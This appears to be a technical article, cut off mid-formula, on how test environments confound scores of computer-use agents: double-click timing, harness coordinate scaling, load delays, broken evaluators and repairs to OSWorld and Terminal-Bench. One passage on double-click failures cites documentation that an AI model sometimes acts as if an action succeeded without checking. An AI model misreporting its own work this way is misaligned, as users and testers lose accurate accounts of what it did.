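# Environment confounds in tests of computer-use agents

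## How the test environment enters an agent's score

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the same interface people use. It receives screenshots, or data describing what is on the screen, and acts through the mouse and keyboard. Developers test these agents by giving them tasks on a prepared machine, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a sheet as a CSV file, and reporting the share of tasks they complete.

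An agent's score depends on both the agent and the test environment: the machine, operating system, applications, settings, network and starting state. A window that opens slowly can make an agent fail a task it would have finished elsewhere. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a score as the output of a pipeline and warn against reading it as a direct observation of capability. Most readers of a score want to know about the agent alone, for instance whether this month's version is better than last month's, so they need a way to separate the agent's effect on the score from the environment's.

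### One double-click, from screenshot to verdict

Suppose the task is to open a spreadsheet, budget.ods, shown as an icon in a file manager window. The harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out the actions it chooses, takes a screenshot. Screen resolution can differ between two tests, and if the harness shrinks the screenshot of a larger display to the same image size, the icon covers fewer pixels and is harder to click.

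The model reads the picture and chooses to double-click the icon. Testers may allow different amounts of reasoning before this choice. Steel's public leaderboard of agent results lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 33.9% of the available credit on one benchmark with medium reasoning and at 41.5% with the maximum.

Next the harness turns the model's choice into a position on the real screen. AI Engineer's *Computer Use*, a technical guide, gives the conversion for a cropped and resized picture. If the crop starts at o on the screen and holds k image pixels per screen unit, then

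x_screen = o_x + x_image / k_x

and likewise for y. With a crop that starts at (100, 80) and a picture at half size, the image point (120, 60) belongs at (340, 200) on the screen. A harness that left out the division would click at (220, 140) and miss, although the model had pointed at exactly the right spot.

Harnesses also differ in how many actions they let the model send before it sees the screen again. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting completed 18.2% of tasks when it could send actions in batches and 13.9% when it sent them one at a time. The gap is about five tasks out of 108, so chance could account for some of it, and the credit for partly finished tasks was nearly the same (48.9% and 49.1%).

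When an agent double-clicks, the operating system receives two synthetic clicks, which are mouse events generated by software rather than a physical button. The system treats them as a double-click only if, among other conditions, the interval between them is within the double-click threshold, a setting that varies from machine to machine. Keyboard input can go to the wrong place if the window focus, which determines where keystrokes go, changes unexpectedly. In an example from AI Engineer, an agent is about to press Space on a button labelled "Open report" when a dialog appears and takes the focus, so the keystroke activates "Cancel" instead.

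If the double-click registers, the file manager starts the spreadsheet program. The difference at this step may be speed. A control can be visible before it works. On some web pages, for example, buttons appear before the code behind them has loaded, and clicking one before then does nothing. A busy machine would presumably make this delay longer.

After each action, the harness waits and takes a new screenshot. *OSWORLD 2.0* used a three-second pause. If the agent double-clicks a spreadsheet that needs four seconds to load, the screenshot won't show it, and the agent may reasonably conclude that the double-click failed and try something else.

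After a run (one attempt by an agent at one task), an evaluator, either a program or a person, decides whether the agent succeeded. Tests can differ in how strict this check is. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the OSWorld benchmark task by task and found a car-rental task whose instruction gives only the dates, although the evaluator also requires a pick-up time of noon. In another task, the agent must zoom out "a little bit", but the evaluator would accept a uselessly small zoom level of 10%.

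The tester partly decides where the agent ends and the environment begins. Someone buying a finished product gets the model and the harness together and may want a single score for the pair. A tester comparing two models should run both in the same harness because, as Dong and colleagues put it, one model can look competent under one harness and helpless under another.

### The mouse case

In a hypothetical case, a team tests an agent on file-opening tasks. The agent double-clicks the right icons, but almost no files open. Before the next test, the team installs a new version of the agent, and someone changes the test machine's click settings for unrelated reasons. The new version opens nearly every file, and the team reports that the agent has learned to open files.

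For the success to belong to the agent, two things would have to be true that the team never observed. The new agent would have to succeed under the old click settings, and the old agent would have to go on failing under the new ones. Write p(agent, settings) for the success rate of an agent under given settings. The improvement then splits into two parts:

p(new, new) − p(old, old) = [p(new, old) − p(old, old)] + [p(new, new) − p(new, old)]

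The first bracket is the change from switching to the new agent on the old settings, and the second is the change from switching to the new settings with the new agent. Suppose the rate rose from 10% to 90%. If the new agent would have reached 85% on the old settings, the new agent accounts for 75 of the 80 points, but if it would have reached 15%, it accounts for only 5. The team's data are the same in both cases because the team never measured p(new, old), the new agent's rate on the old settings.

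When the agent and the double-click threshold both change between tests, either change alone might have been enough to improve the score. It is also possible that both were needed. For example, the old agent may have clicked only once, while the new one clicks twice but too slowly for the old threshold, so the files open only with the new agent and the new threshold. There is then no single answer to how much of the improvement came from the agent. A crossed design, which tests every agent in every environment condition, measures the effect of each change alone and of both together.

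### Confound, noise, evaluator error and robustness

The click settings in this case are a confound, a factor that differs between the conditions compared and affects the outcome, so that a reader can mistake its effect for the agent's. A change of desktop wallpaper would not be a confound if it made no difference to any run. The click settings would not have been one if they had been equally bad in both tests, because they would have lowered both scores and the test design would not have favoured either version.

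Noise is variation between runs that does not systematically favour one of the conditions compared. For example, if the settings stay the same but the harness's timing varies, making about one double-click in five too slow whichever agent is at work, some runs will fail by chance. Averaging over more runs reduces the resulting error. With a true success rate of 80% and independent runs, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is about 9 percentage points for 20 runs and under 2 points for 500. If a confound such as changed settings causes a 75-point difference, however, that difference will remain after 500 runs, and the narrower error bar will make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

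An evaluator error is a wrong verdict on what happened. For example, an agent's double-click opens budget.ods, but the evaluator records a failure because it checks for a window title from an older version of the spreadsheet program. A faulty check used in two tests distorts both scores, and repairing it between the tests introduces a confound.

Robustness is how well an agent keeps succeeding when the environment varies, so the environment's influence is part of what the tester wants to measure. For example, two agents might use the same unreliable mouse. When a double-click fails, one keeps double-clicking until it runs out of steps, while the other notices that nothing happened, selects the icon and presses Enter. The second agent is more robust, and a test that adjusted scores to remove the difference would discard that information.

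Some agents are probably much more exposed to such faults than others. Epoch AI estimated that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the intended clicking in another 30%. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 used 78% of its action budget on code, programming interfaces and file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 used roughly 37% on those and 37% on the graphical interface, so faulty mouse input would presumably hurt Opus 4.7 more.

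In a robustness test, unlike a confounded one, every agent meets the same disturbance and the tester knows about it. Six OSWorld 2.0 tasks include a moving interface as part of the task, such as a pop-up that drifts across a booking page. Dong and colleagues recommend adding network lag and layout shifts generated from a fixed random seed, so that the tester can replay them.

### Two ways to be wrong

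The team in the mouse case may credit the agent for an improvement that came from a change in the environment. If a customer believes the report and installs the new version on office machines that still have the old click settings, the agent will still fail to open the files. The developers will also keep whatever training change went into the new version and look for similar ones, even though it may have contributed nothing.

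The opposite error is to blame the agent for a fault in the environment. If the team had stopped after the first test, it might have spent weeks training the agent to click, which it could already do, or a buyer might have rejected a good product. This error is the more dangerous one for a safety team testing whether an agent can do something harmful, because an agent that fails the test might succeed on a better machine.

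Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and concluded that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 runs the evaluator had rejected acceptable work. In 7 the task was broken, as when an OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. Two language models judged all 150 runs from the logged reasoning, actions and screenshots, and two groups of people judged 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The judges did not agree closely, and their separate estimates of the error rate on the 104 shared runs ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it does not measure how often agents receive undeserved passes.

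The audit may also miss faults like the one in the mouse case. The most common diagnosis among the 122 failures it attributed to the agent, with 36 cases, was repeating an action while the screen stayed the same. In one, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times. A machine that failed to register double-clicks would leave much the same record, because a log of repeated clicks does not by itself show that the machine received them. Dong and colleagues worked from existing logs and ran no agents themselves, so they could not directly check whether another machine would have responded. Nothing in the audit suggests that such faults were common.

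### OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

Much of the measured evidence on environment effects comes from the OSWorld family of benchmarks. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced 369 tasks in ordinary desktop applications, all on an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine. A configuration file sets up each task's starting state, and a script checks the state of the machine at the end. Many testers leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so the count is also commonly given as 361. In 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%. The maintainers, XLANG Lab, issued a repaired version in July 2025, described in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

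Agents have since come close to the maximum score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, listed Intelligence-Indeed Agent first in August 2026 with 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in a single run. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors and found that about 10% relied on live web data, though the two groups may overlap. The best scores were just under 70% at the time, and later repairs may have lowered the share of faulty tasks. Still, a four-point gap between two agents scoring near 90% could come from problems with the tasks as easily as from differences between the agents.

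A score based on the final state doesn't show where a run went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) therefore divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, and the finer scoring revealed clicking mistakes among other failures.

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 much longer tasks. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours for one, against roughly two minutes in the original. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and Epoch AI distinguishes two ways of adding them up: binary accuracy counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score averages the fraction passed. The benchmark's own team ran the agents on rented Amazon machines, several at a time, using larger machines where a task needed them and sending all web traffic through a residential proxy. The best agent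 at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Later results on Steel's leaderboard are far higher:

| Agent | Partial score | Binary accuracy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release, modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Run by Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | Offline subset of the August release, simulated latency |
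| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | not listed | Average of five runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not listed | Offline subset of the August release, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Benchmark team's own run, June release |

The rise since June is much too large to come from differences in test conditions alone. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% when the benchmark team ran it and 55.7% in a table from Anthropic, so who ran the test made little difference in that case. Differences in conditions could still change the order of neighbouring rows. Claude Opus 5 has three partial scores on the same leaderboard: 70.6% from Anthropic, 70.2% on the offline subset in OpenAI's launch table, and 68.3% from Snorkel AI, another co-author of the benchmark. The lowest would put it below Gemini 4 Argon.

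## How a double-click registers or fails

A mouse reports button presses and releases, not double-clicks. The operating system or the application determines whether two presses count as a double-click, so the same two presses can open a file on one machine and only select it on another.

### Time, distance and target

The two presses must fall within the double-click time, which on Windows is a system-wide setting. According to Microsoft, the default is 500 milliseconds and the maximum is 5,000, and a program that changes the value changes it for every window. Unrelated software installed on a test machine could therefore alter how the file manager responds to an agent. Testers can record the setting with each run by calling a Windows function that returns the current value.

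On Linux, the limit usually comes from the toolkit, the library an application uses to draw its windows and buttons. The two most common toolkits, GTK and Qt, both allow 400 milliseconds by default, although desktop settings can override that default. An application can also have its own rules, so two programs on the same Linux desktop may treat the same pair of presses differently.

The presses must also be close together on the screen. GNU's *Repeat Events* explains that the text editor Emacs requires them to be at approximately the same position. GTK allows a distance of 5 pixels by default, since a person's hand moves a little between clicks. Agents should rarely fail this condition because the harness normally sends both clicks without moving the pointer in between.

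Finally, both presses must reach the same target. If a dialog opens under the pointer between the presses, the second press goes to the dialog and the file manager receives only a single click. A longer interval makes this more likely. The screen can also change while the agent is deciding where to click, which usually takes far longer than the double-click.

If two clicks on an icon come too far apart, the file manager treats them as two single clicks, which usually select the icon without opening anything. In the Windows file manager, two slow clicks on a file's name can instead start renaming the file. An agent that assumed the spreadsheet budget.ods had opened and began typing could then rename it. This assumption is realistic, since Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, warns that Claude sometimes acts as if an action had succeeded without checking the result.

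### Worn switches and debouncing

A physical mouse button can add extra clicks. Pressing it brings two metal contacts together, and they may bounce apart and meet again several times within a few milliseconds. The computer would register several presses if the extra ones weren't removed, which is called debouncing. The mouse, the operating system or both may do this.

Most Linux desktops read mouse input through a library called libinput, which debounces buttons in two ways. When a press, a release and another press arrive in very quick succession, libinput ignores the release and the second press. It can also ignore a brief false release while the user holds the button down, but it turns this filter on only after detecting such a fault in the device.

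As a mouse switch wears, its contacts may bounce for longer than the debounce filter allows for, and one click then reaches the application as two. The second press comes well within the 400 or 500 milliseconds allowed for a double-click, so the application opens a file that the user only wanted to select. An intended double-click can also become a triple-click. Emacs then runs the double-click command if the triple-click has no command of its own, but many other text editors would select a whole line or paragraph.

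Debouncing sets a minimum interval between presses, and the double-click threshold sets a maximum. People rarely click fast enough to fall below the minimum, but software can, if its clicks pass through the debouncing filter at all.

### When a new mouse can change an agent's score

An agent's clicks usually bypass the filter and the rest of the mouse hardware. Many harnesses on Linux create them with xdotool, a command-line program. According to its Debian manual page, *XDOTOOL(1)*, the program simulates input through XTEST, an extension of the X11 display system. The clicks enter at the display server, so they never pass through a mouse's switch, cable or driver.

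The physical mouse is often even further removed from the agent's desktop. Anthropic's reference setup runs the desktop inside a container, on a virtual display. The desktop recipe in OpenAI's developer guide also sends its input events into a container. A mouse plugged into the host computer has no connection to the desktop the agent is using. If the team in the mouse case had replaced a worn mouse and changed nothing else, the agent's score should have stayed the same.

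The mouse matters when testers compare an agent with people. The people who set a human baseline use real mice, and a faulty switch could make them fail tasks or take longer. The agent would then look better even though its own score had not changed.

Testers who cannot install software on the machine they want to test may have the agent click through a small USB device that the computer recognises as a mouse. Presses from the device pass through the normal driver, and debouncing could remove the second of two presses that come only 10 milliseconds apart. Replacing the device or updating its firmware could then change the agent's score.

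Someone who plugs in a new mouse may also install the manufacturer's software or adjust the double-click speed to suit their hand. Synthetic clicks bypass the hardware, but the double-click speed setting still applies to them. The agent's score might jump the day the new mouse arrives, and the team would naturally blame the old mouse for the earlier failures, even though the changed setting caused the improvement.

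The last exception is a computer that the agent shares with its owner. *OpenGCUA* (2026) describes a harness that Zhou, Li and colleagues at Alibaba built for this situation. On a shared desktop, a physical mouse that drifts or sends extra clicks could move the pointer or add a press between the agent's two clicks.

### A double-click with a 500-millisecond pause

Developers who build on a model, rather than the model's makers, usually decide how quickly an agent double-clicks, because the model only asks for a double-click and the developer's code has to produce it. When Anthropic released its first computer-use interface in October 2024, Willison (2024) pointed out that developers had to provide the computer themselves.

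One published tool written for that first interface does so with this xdotool command:

click --repeat 2 --delay 500 1

The tool clicks button 1, the left button, twice with a 500-millisecond pause between clicks. The rest of its code closely resembles Anthropic's own demonstration program, but people edit such copies, so the figure is certain only for this tool. Anthropic's program may have used a different pause then or since.

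Debian's manual gives 12 milliseconds as the time between xdotool's press and release. Adding the 500-millisecond pause between clicks, the second press should follow the first by about 512 milliseconds, well over the 400 milliseconds that GTK and Qt allow. On a Linux desktop with default settings, nearly every double-click from this tool would presumably arrive as two single clicks. This is inferred from the code and the default settings, and no one is known to have observed the failure in a test. A file manager would still work if someone had raised the threshold to 600 milliseconds or if it opened files with a single click.

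Other published code spaces the two presses differently. A C# sample in OpenAI's guide pauses for 100 milliseconds, which puts the presses about 112 milliseconds apart. A Ruby sample in the same guide sets no pause, so xdotool's default interval applies. A team that started from these samples when rewriting its harness in another language could change the timing of the agent's double-clicks without changing the model.

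Some tools let an agent request a double-click explicitly. In *How to run Claude computer use demo on macOS*, wong2 (2024) replaced xdotool with cliclick, which has its own double-click command. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* describes a browser tool that takes the number of clicks as a parameter, with 2 meaning a double-click, so the browser presumably doesn't need to infer one from the timing. An agent might therefore double-click reliably on web pages but fail elsewhere on the desktop.

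Anthropic's current documentation lists double_click among 17 actions but doesn't specify the interval between the two clicks. The sample code handles only screenshots, single clicks and typing, and leaves the other actions to the developer. The page also includes a helper function that clicks and then waits half a second, because some applications need time to respond. This delay is sensible for single clicks, but a developer who built a double-click by calling the function twice would put the presses more than 500 milliseconds apart.

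The agent can make the same mistake by requesting two single clicks in a row. In the October 2024 tool, the harness waits two seconds after each click before taking a screenshot, so the second click comes far too late to count as a double-click under any usual threshold. Only a Windows machine with its limit set near the 5-second maximum might register the two clicks as a double-click.

### Why the log may look normal

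When a double-click is too slow, the harness still reports success, because xdotool sent both clicks as instructed. This matters particularly when the agent sends several actions at once. Anthropic tells developers to stop such a batch at the first action that fails, because later actions depend on earlier ones. But the harness doesn't detect a slow double-click as a failure, so it goes on to type the next text into whatever window has focus.

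Anthropic's troubleshooting table for clicks would not help much here either. It covers clicks that land in the wrong place or on the wrong element, and its suggested fixes are changes to scaling, resolution or instructions. If an agent double-clicks the right icon but the double-click doesn't register, a developer could try everything in the table without finding the cause.

Users of older automation software have had similar problems. Sikuli is a tool that finds items on the screen by their appearance and operates the mouse. In a question titled *double click, right click and click don't work sometimes in windowsXP*, a user described a simple script that worked on one computer but not another. On the second computer, the log still recorded each double-click at the expected position, and the command returned its usual value.

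Another user, Selva D, reported in *Double click works inconsistently* that a double-click sometimes only selected the item, as two separate clicks would. Selva D doubted that timing was the cause, having added waits to the script. But waiting before or after a double-click does not change the interval between its two clicks, so a slow second click could still be the cause. Neither user had found the cause, and other explanations, such as a window without focus, would also fit what they saw.

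### The chance that a double-click registers

The interval between two synthetic clicks varies slightly from one attempt to the next, because the computer is doing other things at the same time. Suppose it follows a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation s, and the threshold is T. The chance that the double-click meets the time condition is then

P = Φ((T − d) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The fraction inside the brackets is the distance between the average interval and the threshold, measured in standard deviations. With s = 20 milliseconds, an assumed value, the results are:

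| Average interval d | Threshold T = 400 ms | Threshold T = 500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 112 ms | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 500 ms | 0.00003% | 50% |
| 512 ms | 0.000001% | 27% |

If the interval between clicks averages 500 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 20, a threshold of 400 milliseconds would register about one double-click in 3.5 million. Raising the threshold to 500 brings the chance to one half, and raising it to 550 brings it to 99.4%. Most of the change happens between about 460 and 540 milliseconds, where the chance rises from 2.5% to 97.5%. Changing the threshold outside that range has little effect.

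The normal distribution is only a rough model. For d = 10 it implies that about 31% of intervals are negative, which is impossible, though this hardly matters when the threshold is 400. The more important problem is that the true chance at a threshold of 500 is probably well below the model's 50%, because a program set to pause for 500 milliseconds normally resumes at that moment or slightly later, and rarely earlier. A tester who needs the actual number would have to record when the presses arrive.

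Retrying helps only if each double-click has a reasonable chance of registering. If that chance is 50% and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will register 87.5% of the time. If it is 0.00003%, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts registers is still only about 0.03%. Long tasks may need several double-clicks to register. If each has a 90% chance and the agent never retries, all five double-clicks in a task that needs five will register only 59% of the time.

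### From 80 to 56

The effect on a test score depends on how many tasks need a double-click. Take a test of 100 tasks, of which 30 need one and 70 do not. These numbers are invented for the example. On a working machine, the agent solves 80% of each kind:

0.8 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 56 + 24 = 80

If no double-click registers and the agent finds no other way to open a file, it loses all 24 points from the second group and scores 56. On 100 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 6 points, so a statistical test would very likely treat a 24-point drop as a real change, although the change would be in the machine rather than the agent.

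The loss is proportional to the number of tasks affected. If only 5 of the 100 tasks needed a double-click, the score would fall from 80 to 76. This four-point drop is hard to distinguish from noise in a single test, but it is as large as many gaps between neighbouring agents on a leaderboard.

An agent may also find another way. After a failed double-click, the icon is usually still selected, and pressing Enter opens it in most file managers. Nothing prevents an agent from doing this with the usual tools. Anthropic's interface includes a key action that can press Return, and its documentation suggests keyboard shortcuts for controls that Claude finds difficult to operate with the mouse. Let q be the chance that the double-click registers, and r the chance that the agent finds a working alternative if it does not. If the alternative costs too few actions to matter, the expected score is

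56 + 24 × [q + (1 − q) × r]

With q = 0, an agent that never tries Enter scores 56, one that tries it half the time scores 68, and one that always tries it scores 80. All three would score 80 on a machine with a higher threshold, so a test of opening files on a normal machine would not reveal this difference in robustness.

Pressing Enter has limits. If the slow clicks have started a rename, the first Enter only confirms the old name, and the agent has to press it again. In an application where a double-click selects a word, Enter would replace or split the text. The agent also has to notice that nothing opened before it can try anything else.

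Many newer agents can avoid the mouse. Zhou and colleagues use the term "generalist computer-use agents" for systems that choose at each step among the screen, the shell, the interfaces of other programs and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the controls in a window. Such an agent could open budget.ods with a single shell command, so the double-click threshold would not affect it. When Zhou and colleagues gave eight models all these options on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the average partial score was 19.6 points higher than with the graphical interface alone, and the models took 53% fewer steps per task. The study did not measure how much of the gain came from avoiding unreliable clicks, and most of it may have come from other causes, such as doing many operations in one program.

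An agent with a shell could score 80 on a machine where no double-click works, while an agent restricted to the mouse scores 56. A tester who saw only the first score would have no reason to suspect a problem with the machine.

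## Case reports from benchmark teams, laboratories and long-running agents

The slow double-click in the previous section is an inference from published code and default settings. Case reports describe faults that people encountered while running real tests. They come from benchmark maintainers who write up a repair, laboratories that disclose a setting they changed, and people running an agent who find out why it got stuck. These reports can establish that a fault happened and how it altered a result, but they rarely show how many points of a score the fault explains, because measuring that requires running the same agents with and without the fault.

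### The OSWorld repair of July 2025

XLANG Lab put more than 400 hours into four rounds of checks before releasing OSWorld in April 2024. Over the next fifteen months it still collected reports of about 300 problems, many of them from companies that build agents, such as Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. About ten people then spent roughly two months fixing the problems.

One affected task asks the agent to copy a picture to the position of the text cursor in an open document. The setup script opened the document in LibreOffice Writer and pressed the down key eight times, 10 milliseconds apart, which should put the cursor on the ninth line. If Writer was still loading, the presses would have had no effect, and the cursor would have stayed on the first line.

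An agent that started from there would see an ordinary document with the cursor at the top. It might insert the picture at the cursor, as asked, and presumably fail because the evaluator expected it on line nine. The cause would not appear in the agent's log, since the fault happened before the first screenshot. The same agent would pass on a faster machine. XLANG Lab found that timing dependencies like this had spoiled the setup of several tasks, and it changed the command that opens files so that the script waits for the command to finish.

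LibreOffice took a minute to open the first time it ran on a new machine in Amazon's cloud, because the cloud service copies each part of a stored disk only when a program first needs it. An agent that received a screenshot every three seconds would see about 20 before the program appeared. The team cut the disk image from 50 to 25 gigabytes, adjusted the disk speed and tuned the pauses between actions for two sizes of rented machine. It had run into "seemingly absurd situations where machine performance correlates with evaluation results", though it did not say how strong the correlation was.

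Missing fonts caused a different problem. When a document uses a font that isn't installed, LibreOffice substitutes another, which can change line breaks and text size. An agent could then make the right edit and still produce a file that differs from the expected one. The team installed all the fonts that the document and presentation tasks need.

Other faults came from the network. Google and several shopping sites showed CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out. Some sites, such as NBA.com, refused connections from certain addresses or regions. An agent's score could therefore depend on where the tester connected from. It could also depend on the date, because the car-rental site Budget.com added CAPTCHAs after the task was created. The task setup files were sometimes unavailable too, because Google Drive temporarily blocked all downloads when too many people fetched them.

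XLANG Lab moved the files to another host, sent some traffic through proxies and replaced a few heavily protected sites with similar ones. The lab and its collaborators hosted 31 websites themselves for *OSWORLD 2.0*. Self-hosting isn't possible for benchmarks that need the open web. Dong and colleagues examined 23 recorded failures from AssistantBench, a test of web research, and judged that the websites or the search engines had made 5 of the tasks impossible. In one, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google.

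### Telling the environment from the instructions and the scoring

Many of the 300 problems would have occurred even if the machine had worked perfectly. Some instructions were ambiguous. An agent told to make a background purple could reasonably choose a light or a dark shade, and "fill all blank cells" might mean the whole sheet or only the table. Other problems were in the scoring. One task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. The evaluator should accept the result whether or not the agent double-spaces the empty line too. In another task, the team had assumed that nobody could change the background of VS Code as requested, so the evaluator would have failed an agent that did it with an extension.

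A tester can often tell these faults apart by giving the task to a few competent people on the test machine. If none of them can finish it, something is probably wrong with the environment. If they finish it in different but sensible ways, the instruction is ambiguous. If the evaluator rejects work that everyone considers correct, the scoring is wrong.

A change to a website can make a task impossible or break its evaluator. When speedtest.net removed its option to export results as a CSV file, the corresponding task became impossible. When a site only rearranges its pages, an agent may still complete the task, but the evaluator can no longer detect the result. Epoch AI cites a TripAdvisor hotel search whose evaluator checks for items at exact positions in the page's code. After a redesign, it would mark every agent as failing, even one that searched correctly.

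The kind of fault affects which comparisons remain valid. An evaluator that wrongly rejects one spacing style does so on every machine until someone fixes it, but it can still favour one agent over another if the two format documents differently. An environment fault, such as a slow disk or a blocked address, can come and go between two tests of the same agent, as in the mouse case.

Repairing a benchmark can make old and new scores harder to compare. XLANG Lab tried to keep them roughly comparable by mainly correcting evaluators and, by its own account, rewriting instructions only when it had to. But Epoch AI found that the July update had affected most of the instructions, and that the lab had changed about 10% of them again since then. Wherever a repair made a task easier, later models would appear to have improved more than they had. The lab also kept the repaired benchmark in the same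 place as the old one, and many people still called it OSWorld, so a score under that name may come from any of several versions.

Dong and colleagues' audit included 57 recorded failures from the repaired OSWorld, and they considered ten of those verdicts wrong. In eight cases the evaluator had rejected acceptable work, and in two the task was broken. Visible scoring errors were therefore more common than visible environment faults in this small sample, though a setup fault like the misplaced cursor would be easy to miss in the logs.

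It is hard to say how much the 300 problems had distorted scores, because XLANG Lab published new results for many agents but did not compare any agent's scores before and after the repair. Faults that lower scores are probably over-represented among the 300, since companies have much more reason to investigate a task their agent failed than one it passed. XLANG Lab complained that most people who find a fault never report it, and that some change the tasks on their own machines to get higher scores.

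### OpenAI's dock and 35 missing tasks

According to OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (January 2025), the company tested its first computer-use agent on the virtual machine that OSWorld's makers distribute, but moved the dock, the bar of application icons, from the left edge of the screen to the right. It had found that this slightly improved the agent's performance.

OpenAI gave neither a figure nor a reason. One possible explanation is that a dock on the left sits next to menus and file lists, where a click slightly too far left would start a program. The gain could also be due to chance. For an agent that solves about 40% of 369 tasks, the difference between two independent full runs has a standard error of up to 3.6 percentage points, so a slight gain could easily appear without any real effect. OpenAI may have repeated the test often enough to rule this out, but it did not say so.

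If the effect is real, it would be unfair to compare OpenAI's agent, tested with the dock on the right, with another company's agent on the standard desktop, because OpenAI had chosen the layout that suited its own agent. The other agent might have gained as much from moving the dock, or nothing. Two versions of OpenAI's agent could still be compared fairly if both were tested with the dock on the right.

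Settings other than the dock could also differ between laboratories. OpenAI allowed its agent up to 200 steps per task, told it the computer's password and advised it to copy and paste text when typing errors were a concern. The step limit can affect scores a great deal. When XLANG Lab ran OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with different step limits, the model's score ranged from 9.1% to 23.0%.

OpenAI also removed 35 broken tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites. Earlier testers had removed other tasks at other times, and the company warned that results might not be directly comparable. For example, if an agent solves 480 of 600 tasks and 35 of the 600 no longer work, its score is 80% with the broken tasks included and 85% without them. The second score is the better estimate of what the agent can do if the 35 tasks really were impossible. If a tester also removes tasks that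 are merely difficult, the score becomes too high.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0 before and after repair

Terminal-Bench tests agents that work in a command line, with each task in its own container, an isolated software environment. The agents don't normally use a mouse or windows, so the benchmark cannot reveal faults in clicking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after its repair, a comparison that is missing for OSWorld.

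The original had also passed careful checks, including human review and attempts to cheat the evaluators. Within months, its public issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan's team used language models to gather the reports, old logs and task files, and to propose a diagnosis for each task. Another model then reran the reference solution, a known correct answer that should pass. The maintainers decided what to change and repaired 28 of the 89 tasks.

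In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the evaluator did not match. Twelve relied on a package, website or other outside resource that had changed since the release. Eight had environment problems, mostly too little memory, time or processing power. Some tasks had more than one defect. The counts depend on how one classifies the tasks. In its release note of May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) had counted nine tasks with changed outside resources.

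Most scores rose. The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness. The average success rates for each repaired task make it possible to estimate which repairs were responsible. Adding up the changes and dividing by 89 gives the effect on an average agent's total score:

| Defects in the task | Tasks | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and evaluator disagreed (some had other defects too) | 16 | +4.4 points |
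| Environment problem only | 4 | +0.2 points |
| Drift only | 8 | −0.4 points |
| All repaired tasks | 28 | +4.2 points |

Nearly all of the gain came from tasks whose instructions had not matched the evaluator, and five of those tasks account for most of it. In one, which asks for a single file that works as both a C and a Python program, success rose from 5% to 80%. Two of the five also had too little memory or processing power, so part of their gain may be due to the environment.

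The two smaller effects could be chance. In five of the eight tasks with drift alone, the maintainers changed only the reference solution, which agents never see. Success rates on three of those five still fell by 5 to 7 points, which suggests how far a single task's rate can move by chance. The largest fall among the repaired tasks has a known cause, however, and shows that an environment fault can raise a score as well as lower it. A faulty build had left the evaluator for a document-formatting task without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong work. After the repair, success fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

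In contrast to these results, an earlier repair by the Chinese AI company Z.ai suggests that the environment can matter on this benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues recount that Z.ai adjusted the containers of all 89 tasks so that Claude Code would run properly in them. For example, it installed procps, a standard set of system tools, because the agent crashed without it. Z.ai reported that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, or about five more tasks. The size of the environment's effect depended on which agent was running, since the original containers were adequate for some harnesses but not for Claude Code.

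Some infrastructure failures are so obvious that testers discard the run. In an analysis of why agents fail, Buchanan and colleagues set aside about 27% of the runs because a crashed container, an interrupted connection to the model or a similar problem had prevented a usable result. This is sensible, because counting such runs as failures would give an agent that solves 60% of tasks a score of about 44%. But the remaining runs can still contain faults that made the agent's work harder without stopping it.

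### Why a ranking can hold when the scores are wrong

Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, but the order of the 19 agents changed little. The Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after the repair was 0.958, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When Buchanan and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks, 95% of the correlations fell between 0.881 and 0.979.

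A fault that affects every agent equally cannot change their order. Suppose that a share b of the tasks is impossible for everyone, and that an agent solves a share A of the others. Its score is then

S = (1 − b) × A

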